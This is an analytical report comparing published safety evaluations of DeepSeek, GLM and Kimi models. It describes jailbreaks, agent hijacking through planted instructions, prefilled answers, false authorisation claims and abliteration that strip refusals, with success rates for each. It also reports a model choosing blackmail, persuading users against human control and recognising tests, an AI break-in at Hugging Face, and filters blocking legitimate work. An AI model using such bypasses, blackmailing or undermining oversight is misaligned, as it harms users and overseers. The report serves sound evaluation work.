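A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%, which would be very different problems for anyone deploying an agent. The published absolute rates are for particular attacks. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model produced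 none.

Hijacking deserves at least as much attention as the jailbreak result because a hijacked agent works against a user who has done nothing wrong. That user is probably running the model with its original weights and relies on whatever protection they provide. A jailbreak helps someone who already wants something harmful and could also fine-tune the model.

### The politics of the release

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that DeepSeek's weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) reported both the "adversary" label and this directive. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm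 over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a response that treats the evaluation as confirmation of long-standing warnings about Chinese models in general, although CAISI had tested only DeepSeek's.

In the same release, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, and that they were less capable and more expensive to use. A model's account of Chinese history has little to do with whether it will help write malware, so these results shouldn't change estimates of its resistance to jailbreaks.

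Eric Hartford, who makes open models such as Dolphin, attacked the evaluation in an essay titled *The Demonization of DeepSeek: How NIST Turned Open Science into a Security Scare*. He points out that CAISI's report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data exfiltration in DeepSeek's models, and he labels his conclusions about CAISI's motives as opinion. The factual point matters because a reader could easily take "exfiltrated user login credentials" to mean that DeepSeek steals passwords. In the tests, agents gave away credentials because they followed instructions an attacker had planted. The absence of a backdoor doesn't make the agents any harder to hijack, so Hartford's objection applies more to Lutnick's rhetoric than to the measurements. NIST's release, updated on 20 November 2025, still includes Lutnick's statement and contains no reply to the criticism.

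CAISI's later work gives some reason to take its measurements seriously. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. The following spring, CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. An agency intent on making DeepSeek look bad would have had little reason to publish that result. However, cost is easier to check than security, and outsiders can't rerun the whole 2025 evaluation because CAISI built some of its benchmarks privately.

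### Results that depend on the attack

*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, June 2025), an academic comparison, found more mixed results. It tested models from DeepSeek and OpenAI with seven kinds of jailbreak. It used requests from HarmBench, as Cisco had, and HarmBench's automatic classifier to judge the answers.

The choice of models limits what the study can show about either company. It tested five distilled DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, one based on Llama and four on Alibaba's Qwen, but not the full R1. The OpenAI models were 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers accessed these through an API that they say added no moderation. The table gives the percentage of requests that obtained harmful answers from the largest DeepSeek model and two of the GPT models.

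| Attack | DeepSeek, 32B | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 40.0 | 22.2 | 9.7 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 41.2 | 24.7 | 2.6 |
| Optimised strings transferred from other models | 39.3 | 38.6 | 22.3 |
| Words disguised as character drawings | 45.0 | 32.8 | 22.4 |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 36.7 | 47.8 | 22.3 |
| Branching search by another model | 52.8 | 63.0 | 57.7 |
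| Persuasion | 19.4 | 15.2 | 11.6 |
| Prompts that another model writes without feedback | 34.4 | 24.4 | 12.7 |

The DeepSeek model gave harmful answers to 40% of plain requests. Only two of the seven attacks raised that rate by more than two percentage points, and four lowered it. Most of the model's disadvantage against GPT-4 Turbo was therefore already present without a jailbreak. For GPT-4 Turbo, plain requests were a poor guide to the worst case, since the branching search raised its rate from 9.7% to 57.7%. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting both the absolute success rate and the increase over plain requests, and the two models rank differently on these measures.

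They conclude that DeepSeek has partial resistance to automated attacks such as the branching search. The evidence for this is thin for the largest model. Its attack success rate was about five points below GPT-4 Turbo's, a difference that could be due to chance because HarmBench has only 400 text requests, and it was above the later GPT-3.5 Turbo version's 47.6%. The smallest DeepSeek model's rate was only 36.9%, but this doesn't show that it is more cautious, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters may be unable to follow an elaborate prompt or write a harmful answer that satisfies the judge.

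Copyright is a clearer example of this problem. HarmBench tests whether models reproduce protected texts when asked. The larger DeepSeek models never did, while GPT-4 did in 11% of cases. The researchers count the DeepSeek result as robustness, but a small model may not have memorised the text. They also report that every DeepSeek model withstood the jailbreaks in the chemical and biological category. That result is hard to rely on, because in one of their own case studies the 8-billion-parameter model gave a synthesis plan for a banned pesticide.

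Cisco's 100% doesn't contradict the rates in this study, though both come from the same benchmark. Cisco attacked R1, searched for a jailbreak for each request and counted any success, while Wu and colleagues attacked smaller models and scored each of seven methods separately. Counting a request as jailbroken if any of the seven methods worked would give a higher rate than any row of the table, unless the methods all succeeded on the same requests.

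### An old jailbreak and V4 Pro

By spring 2026 DeepSeek had a far more capable model, V4 Pro. CAISI judged it about as capable as GPT-5, roughly eight months behind the American frontier, and the strongest Chinese model CAISI had evaluated by then. The evaluation covered ability and cost but included no jailbreak or hijacking results.

FAR.AI, whose researchers had fine-tuned a distilled version of R1 the year before, tested V4 Pro's safeguards with prompts alone. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, used requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4 Pro refused every request when they asked plainly. With each of three attacks, it answered nearly all of them:

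| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak made for V3.2 | 100% | About 15 minutes | The user's prompt |
| False claim to special authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes | The prompt and the system message |
| False safety assessment at the start of the answer | 99.6% | About 150 minutes | The prompt, the system message and the start of the answer |

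(The system message is a standing instruction that developers can give a model ahead of the user's request.)

Success was between 98% and 100% in every domain. The researchers also report that the jailbroken model was nearly as useful as before in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were not just vague agreement. They published neither the scores for this nor the number of requests, but a rate of 99.6% requires at least 223 requests, more than four times Cisco's 50. They tested no other model for comparison.

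How serious each attack is depends partly on the access it requires. The researchers used DeepSeek's official API throughout and never ran the weights themselves. An ordinary chat user usually controls only the prompt. That is enough for the first attack, which was also the quickest and most successful, but the second and third need a developer's account or a private copy of the model.

People had shared that first jailbreak on social media when V3.2 was DeepSeek's current model, and it worked unchanged on V4 Pro. Struppek and colleagues conclude that any updates DeepSeek made to its safeguards had failed to fix a publicly known weakness. They describe this as a particular danger of open weights, since nobody can patch downloaded copies, but that doesn't explain why the jailbreak worked on a new model. DeepSeek could have trained V4 Pro against it before release and filtered the same text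 in its own API, as a closed vendor would, but the test found no effective defence at either level.

The third attack exploits a weakness that Qi and colleagues demonstrated on Llama-2 in 2024 by supplying the opening words of a harmful answer. Its high success rate fits their view that safety training mostly shapes the start of a response. But it isn't a clean test of that view, because the text supplied in this attack also included a statement that the model had already judged the request to be safe.

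### DeepSeek's record and other Chinese developers

The evidence against DeepSeek's safeguards is strong because it comes from several evaluators. A security company, a government centre and a non-profit research group each found a way to make a full-size DeepSeek model give harmful answers to at least 94% of their requests. Two of the tests covered models released after Cisco's widely reported result, so DeepSeek had already received a public warning.

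It is harder to say whether the safeguards have improved. V4 Pro's perfect record on plain requests may be an improvement over R1, but nobody has published R1's results on the same requests. The few comparisons between DeepSeek's own releases are discouraging. CAISI found R1-0528 more secure than the newer V3.1, and the jailbreak for V3.2 also worked on V4 Pro.

Even V4 Pro's reputation depends on the attack. Ubicloud, a cloud company, gave it 93.5 out of 100 for jailbreak resistance, using two well-known automated attacks. Someone who saw only that score would have no idea that a prompt from social media could get past the model's refusals every time. Ubicloud also found a large difference between two Chinese developers:

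| Model | Refusal of harmful requests | Jailbreak resistance | Resistance to prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 98.1 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4 | 93.5 | 59.0 |

(Prompt injection is the method behind agent hijacking, and higher scores are better throughout.)

On prompt injection, Kimi scored almost the same as Claude, while V4 Pro was far behind both. Ubicloud expanded one of its two injection tests from one scenario to ten, which is still a small number, and its jailbreak scores are as limited a guide to new attacks on Kimi as to new attacks on V4 Pro. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that DeepSeek's weaknesses are inherent to Chinese models. CAISI's July 2026 assessment similarly found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it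 had tested, including DeepSeek V4.

Open-weight models from outside China are also vulnerable to jailbreak prompts. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Cisco tested DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3-32B and GLM 4.5-Air along with five American and European models. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts.

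## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in government and independent tests

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and evaluators soon tested its safeguards. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. SaferAI, an AI safety non-profit, found that the model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given. Both results are probably right, because the two groups gave the model different kinds of tasks.

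Weak safeguards also mattered more on GLM-5.2 than on R1 because GLM-5.2 was more capable. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. Its cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. Z.ai had not reported any results of its own on refusals or agent hijacking.

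### Thirty malicious requests

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with offensive cyber operations, such as planning an attack, sabotaging a system or evading common defences. Many cyber tasks have both legitimate and criminal uses, so each request stated a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. Each model received every request as a single message, first plainly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks was most effective on that model. Other language models graded the answers, and only full compliance counted towards the compliance rate.

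GLM-5.2 complied with a low percentage of the requests in both conditions. The sample is small, and even a model that refused all 30 requests could have a true compliance rate of almost 10%. The jailbreaks also came from a fixed public set, whereas Cisco used a program that searched for a new jailbreak for each request to R1. A determined attacker might therefore get GLM-5.2 to comply more often than CAISI measured.

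CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained. It listed keywords for each request and calculated the percentage that appeared in the response. The best jailbreak tended to lower GLM-5.2's score.

CAISI doesn't explain why. Many jailbreaks ask a model to play a character or follow an odd format, which may make its answer less substantive. A jailbreak can also make a request look more suspicious, so the model may refuse a request it would otherwise have partly answered. Some of Wu and colleagues' jailbreaks had a related effect on a distilled DeepSeek model.

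The detail score is a useful check on the compliance rate, because a jailbreak that makes a model comply more often but answer in less detail may be useless to an attacker. The score is still a rough measure, since an answer can contain all the right terms and be wrong.

### Exploit development without a stated motive

The result was very different when CAISI had GLM-5.2 work as an agent on ten practical tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. Each task supplies a vulnerable version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the patch that fixes the flaw. The model has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) it can. To test the safeguards, CAISI counted how many messages the model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it.

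GLM-5.2 never refused these tasks, which state no malicious purpose. Security researchers do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is, and criminals do it to attack people who have not installed the patch. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with offensive work when the request is not framed as overtly malicious. An attacker may therefore be able to get help without a jailbreak by leaving out the reason for the request.

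How much harm this allows depends on the model's skill. Across all 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the milestones toward full control of the target, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. CAISI tested the Claude and GPT models with their system-level safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can use all of its ability on these tasks.

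### Biology questions and hijacked agents

For biology, CAISI used a private set of sensitive questions and scored the responses for compliance and detail, but not accuracy. GLM-5.2 answered these questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. Its answers contained more relevant detail than the American models'. Public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, as they did for the cyber requests.

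Some of the gap with the American models probably comes from filters, which CAISI left on for those models but did not add to the Chinese ones. A filter blocked 757 of the 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that Agarwal (2026) put to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*. Filters can only add to a model's own refusals, so a difference in safety training could account for at most the gap that CAISI measured.

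GLM-5.2 did best on agent hijacking, where none of the attacks succeeded against it. CAISI placed each model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid malicious instructions in them. The tests covered four attacker aims and three places to hide the instructions. For each combination of aim and hiding place, CAISI chose the best of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another, so that a lucky result on the first set would not inflate the measured success rate.

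CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model, but tested only one attack goal and one place to hide the malicious instructions. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models and fewer than the closed American ones. Its perfect record against public attacks was much better than the result CAISI had reported for DeepSeek's R1-0528, but that record doesn't show that the model is immune to hijacking.

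### No refusals in SaferAI's evaluation

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's public service. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in ability on these tasks.

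The result is more serious because SaferAI used a service where Z.ai could have screened requests, but no safeguard stopped its tasks. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and, according to The Next Web, did not answer TechCrunch's questions about the evaluation.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, and also tested the models on longer attacks on simulated networks. It estimates that GLM-5.2 trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, whereas open-weight models trailed by six to ten months for most of 2025.

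Safeguards barely hindered these tests. V4 Pro occasionally refused a short task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but UK AISI got past these refusals by retrying a few times. Retrying would cost an attacker little, since V4 Pro cost about $0.28 per task on the tasks it solved every time. UK AISI was measuring ability and treated refusals as an obstacle, so it published no refusal rate to compare with CAISI's.

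### Wording, task and hosting

The tests of GLM-5.2 differed in at least three ways:

| Test | What the model received | Where it ran | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, cyber requests | Single messages with a stated malicious purpose | CAISI's servers, no added filters | Refused most |
| CAISI, exploit development | Agent tasks with no stated malicious purpose | CAISI's servers, no added filters | Refused none |
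| CAISI, biology | Sensitive questions | CAISI's servers, no added filters | Answered less often than other Chinese models, more often than American ones |
| SaferAI | Offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks | Z.ai's public service | Refused none |
| UK AISI | Short cyber tasks and simulated network attacks | A host other than Z.ai | Safeguards hardly interfered |

The cyber results are consistent with each other if GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when a request states a harmful purpose. CAISI designed its 30 requests to state one, while a benchmark task usually just describes a technical problem.

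Another possible explanation is the type of task. Developers may have trained the model to refuse mostly in conversations, and those refusals might not carry over to long agent tasks where each step looks like routine programming. No evaluator tested these explanations separately. Evaluators could test the effect of wording by giving GLM-5.2 the same exploit tasks with and without a stated malicious purpose, and the effect of working as an agent by asking for the same exploit in a single message.

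Hosting explains less about the results for GLM-5.2 than about the comparison with American models. SaferAI saw no refusals on Z.ai's service, where a filter could only have added them. CAISI also ran the compressed version of the model that Z.ai appears to serve. The difference in biology therefore more likely comes from the questions. The sensitive questions in CAISI's private set may be more alarming than SaferAI's dual-use tasks, but nobody has given the model both sets under the same conditions.

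The tests without stated malice are more informative about the risk of misuse, because a competent criminal has no reason to reveal criminal intent to the model and can rewrite the request after a refusal. The 30 malicious requests are better evidence of whether GLM-5.2 would stop someone careless or impulsive. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed.

### Kimi K3 in the joint government assessment

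Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and published their first results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations.

K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on both tests the institutes describe. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 (21.4% in CAISI's earlier report). K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most cyber-capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

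The other test was a simulated attack on a corporate network, which UK AISI and CAISI estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators had given it initial access to the network, which had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attack, so the result applies to small, weakly defended networks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. Third parties can therefore now run the model on their own hardware.

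The institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted. They report no results for openly malicious requests, sensitive biology or hijacking. K3 might refuse plainly criminal requests as often as GLM-5.2 did, and the joint assessment contains no evidence against this.

### One model in two configurations

Agarwal put openly unsafe requests to K3 in an audit for Anzen Research, published on 10 August. The audit used XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that merely sound dangerous, so that it can detect excessive caution as well as excessive compliance. Agarwal tested K3 through Moonshot's service, with the model's reasoning and Moonshot's filter both on. He also tested the official weights through Together, a hosting company, with reasoning off and no filter:

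| | Moonshot's service: reasoning on, filter on | Weights at Together: reasoning off, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Refused safe requests | 70% | 4.0% |
| Refused unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |
| Chose blackmail in a simulated scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Tried to persuade users on topics that undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

The filter accounts for most of K3's apparent caution on safe requests. Moonshot's service returned an empty answer to most of these requests, and to 93.1% of the harmless items in a biology knowledge test, probably because the filter blocked them before they reached the model.

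The other differences are harder to interpret. Agarwal attributes the increase in blackmail to the change in reasoning mode, but the filter changed at the same time. A run with reasoning on and the filter off would have helped to separate the two. The audit's appendix also lists different XSTest figures, 44.2% for unsafe requests and 98.0% for safe ones, so the exact refusal rates are uncertain, though the general warning about configurations doesn't depend on them.

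Agarwal used all 313 StrongREJECT prompts, compared with the 60 in FAR.AI's fine-tuning study. K3 scored 0.048 on a scale where lower is safer, compared with 0.032 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.053 for GPT-4o and 0.203 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

K3's low score on this test does not rule out serious weaknesses elsewhere. V4 Pro was the safest of the four on the same test, even though the jailbreak from social media had defeated it every time.

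K3 also often recognised the blackmail scenario and similar scenarios as tests. Agarwal read 100 of its responses and found that all of them explicitly identified the situation as a test. More than half named Anthropic, whose researchers had published the original scenarios. Awareness did not reliably predict behaviour, since K3 behaved badly in some scenarios it had recognised and well in others. Still, if a model can tell that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act in ordinary use.

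### Mindgard's jailbreak and Moonshot's reply

In July, Mindgard, a British AI security testing company, bypassed the safeguards of two Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Vallance (2026) reports for the BBC in *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* that the models told the researchers how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said that a jailbroken model would discuss any topic and volunteer ideas about other harmful topics.

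Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside input and was discussing the findings with Mindgard. It has also begun an internal review. The Israeli news site Ynet (2026) reports that Moonshot did not dispute the findings but criticised Mindgard for making them public. Garraghan replied that Mindgard had told Moonshot about the findings on 27 July and had withheld key details of its method. Two months' notice gives a company a reasonable opportunity to fix a hosted service, but not copies that users have already downloaded.

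A demonstration like this shows that a jailbreak exists, but not how often it works or whether the advice would help someone without the expertise to judge it. It also shows the limits of a good benchmark score, because Ubicloud gave K2.6 a score of 100 out of 100 for jailbreak resistance.

Moonshot's later K3.1 Pro has a similar weakness. In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When they started its answer with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%. V4 Pro had failed against the same kind of attack, so models from more than one Chinese developer have refusals that depend heavily on the first words of an answer.

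Closed models can also be jailbroken. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### The use of fewer refusals to defenders

Some security specialists see GLM-5.2's willingness to do technical cyber work as an advantage. Their main example is Hugging Face's response to the July break-in by models that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's investigators had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and wanted language models to reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

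The investigators first tried commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. These were no help because the provider's safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2 on their own hardware and, by Hugging Face's account, finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company.

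Commentators quickly drew broader conclusions from the incident. *When guardrails go wrong*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, presents it as reversing the story that closed models protect people from dangerous open ones. Wei's (2026) South China Morning Post article, *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, contrasts GLM-5.2's usefulness with Washington's portrayal of Chinese models as a security threat. The headline overstates GLM-5.2's role, because the model analysed the attack after Hugging Face's own monitoring had detected it.

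The incident is good evidence that filters can block legitimate work at a critical moment, but weaker evidence for removing refusals from the model itself. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refuses most openly malicious requests, but it still helped the investigators. They needed a capable model that would read attack code, running on machines where no vendor's filter could interrupt them. Hugging Face does not mention trying any other open-weight model, so another might have worked just as well.

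Hugging Face says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises defenders to vet a model they can run themselves before an incident occurs. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise advises security teams to plan for the possibility that safeguards will block their investigations. GLM-5.2 looked like a plausible choice even before the break-in. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it on a par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities.

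Overbroad safeguards also hinder safety research. During the Kimi audit, Agarwal sent biology test questions through OpenAI's models, after which OpenAI revoked his access key for prohibited biological use.

Vendors can reduce this problem by giving vetted users more freedom. Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos Preview, which it first offered to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This approach requires control over who can use the model, so it cannot give defenders access to an open-weight model while keeping it from criminals. It also helps only users the vendor has approved by the time they need it.

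Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The Hugging Face case doesn't refute that objection because, unlike most hospitals, the company had engineers who could run a very large model on its own machines within days.

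No one has measured whether attackers or defenders gain more from a model like GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, argues that the lax safeguards of Z.ai's next model significantly help malicious actors, but accepts that the model's abilities can also benefit defenders.

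## GLM-5.3 with its refusals intact and removed

CAISI, SaferAI and UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 only as Z.ai had released it. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often its successor, GLM-5.3, refused harmful requests before and after they edited the refusals out of its weights. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI and the AI security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, so Anthropic's report can be compared with some outside evidence.

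### The two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 without publishing the weights. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company planned to release them about two weeks later, after completing security assessments and strengthening the model's safeguards. In the meantime, it would give access to selected launch partners. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users through a "trusted access" programme. This resembled Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview.

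According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known security flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two models.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Z.ai's two-week delay as a period of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. It contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the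 models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which OpenRouter users had already tried under the name Ox Alpha.

Z.ai does not seem to have published the results of its safety testing, so outsiders can't tell what the partners found or whether Z.ai changed the model's refusals in response. Comparing the refusal rates of the version the partners received and the version Z.ai released would have shown whether it did.

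### Three ways past a refusal

Anthropic put GLM-5.3 in a simulated environment and asked it to carry out a cyberattack. The model refused when the request was openly malicious. The researchers then tried three ways round the refusal. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that they ran each one 50 times:

| Way round the refusal | Runs in which GLM-5.3 engaged | What the attacker must control |
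|---|---|---|
| False claim that the attack is an authorised exercise | 64% | The prompt |
| Supplying the start of the model's reasoning | 92% | The prompt and the start of the output |
| Abliteration | 100% | The weights |

With 50 runs, these rates are approximate. An abliterated model that engaged in every run could still have a true refusal rate of about 6%. The percentages measure whether the model took part in the attack, not whether the attack worked.

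GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests but helped with exploit development when nobody stated a motive, which left open how much the refusals depended on the stated purpose. Anthropic kept the type of task the same but falsely claimed that the work was authorised, and GLM-5.3, which had refused, then engaged in about two runs out of three. This supports the idea that the refusals depend heavily on the stated purpose. It is not quite the same as leaving the motive out, because the researchers gave the model a false reason to think the work was legitimate.

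A 64% success rate is also enough for most attackers, who can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed about 95% of the time. Supplying the start of the reasoning is more reliable but requires more control over how the model runs. A similar attack succeeded against DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

These rates are a less certain guide to real use because the setting was simulated. Kimi K3 often identified simulated scenarios as tests, and GLM-5.3 may have done the same. If it judged that nobody could be hurt, it might have helped more often than it would in a real attack.

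Fasano and colleagues say that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. According to Vonk, only the false claim of authorisation was a fair comparison between GLM-5.3 and Claude. Anthropic's API doesn't let customers write the start of the model's reasoning, and customers can't edit Claude's weights because they don't have access to them. The comparison shows that Claude is harder to misuse as Anthropic sells it, but not that its safety training would survive the same attacks, which only Anthropic could test.

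### Refusal rates before and after the edit

For the abliteration tests, Anthropic used three public benchmarks of plainly harmful requests, which cover much more than cyberattacks. Z.ai's unmodified GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes this rate as similar to that of Anthropic's own models.

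After the edit, refusals almost disappeared. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, a Japanese report on the tests, gives refusal rates of about 3% on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT. Tom's Hardware reports a single figure of 6%, which is close to the average of those three. If Anthropic used every text request in both HarmBench and StrongREJECT, the edited model refused about eight of HarmBench's 400 and 38 of StrongREJECT's 313.

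GLM-5.3-Flash still refused 14% of requests after abliteration. Its refusals may have been harder to remove, or the researchers may have edited the smaller model less thoroughly. Each model was edited only once, so it is unclear which explanation is correct. Either way, a 14% refusal rate would do little to stop a persistent attacker.

The edited model kept most of its ability. ITmedia reports that it matched the original on tests of scientific ability and that its scores on some cyber tests fell by only a few per cent. This makes the evidence stronger than that from the 2025 experiments on DeepSeek's distilled models, which did not test general ability after fine-tuning. The cyber scores matter most because a model can keep its scientific knowledge and still become worse at a long attack in which each step depends on the one before. ITmedia's wording does not rule out larger losses on other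 cyber tests.

Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes an example that Anthropic published in which the edited model recognised the risks of a harmful instruction but followed it anyway. Xu and colleagues saw something similar in their fine-tuned DeepSeek model. A single example can't show how common this is in GLM-5.3, but it suggests that an attack can remove a model's tendency to refuse without removing its ability to recognise harm.

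Anthropic's edit took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $4,400. Vonk reports Anthropic's estimate that an experienced team would need only about $1,200. Most attackers would not have to pay for an edit at all, because other developers put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release. Tom's Hardware says Anthropic's result is less surprising because such versions, made mainly for simulated attacks, are common on Hugging Face.

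Running the model is a bigger obstacle. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, which an attacker has to rent or already have access to. This rules out casual use on a laptop, but not use by a criminal group with a modest budget.

### How capable the model is

Removing refusals matters only if the model can then do serious harm. Anthropic tested that capability on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On an internal benchmark of 100 tasks, in which a model tries to take full control of a program's execution, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved none, and Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored 0%.

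Anthropic interprets the internal results as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold. Four successes are weak evidence for that, since a model with a true success rate of 2% would fail all 100 tasks about one time in eight. The ExploitBench result and the sessions in which Anthropic's researchers worked with the model are stronger evidence. In one session, GLM-5.3 worked for a day on a popular browser with less than an hour of human attention. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another, GLM-5.3-Flash turned known Chrome flaws into a working attack in eight hours for $20.40. Anthropic reported the unknown browser flaws to the maintainer.

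CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic's report. It called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but placed it about four months behind the American frontier. According to Vonk, the model scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, compared with 100% for the best American model, and 9.4% on another benchmark, ExploitGym, compared with 44.4%.

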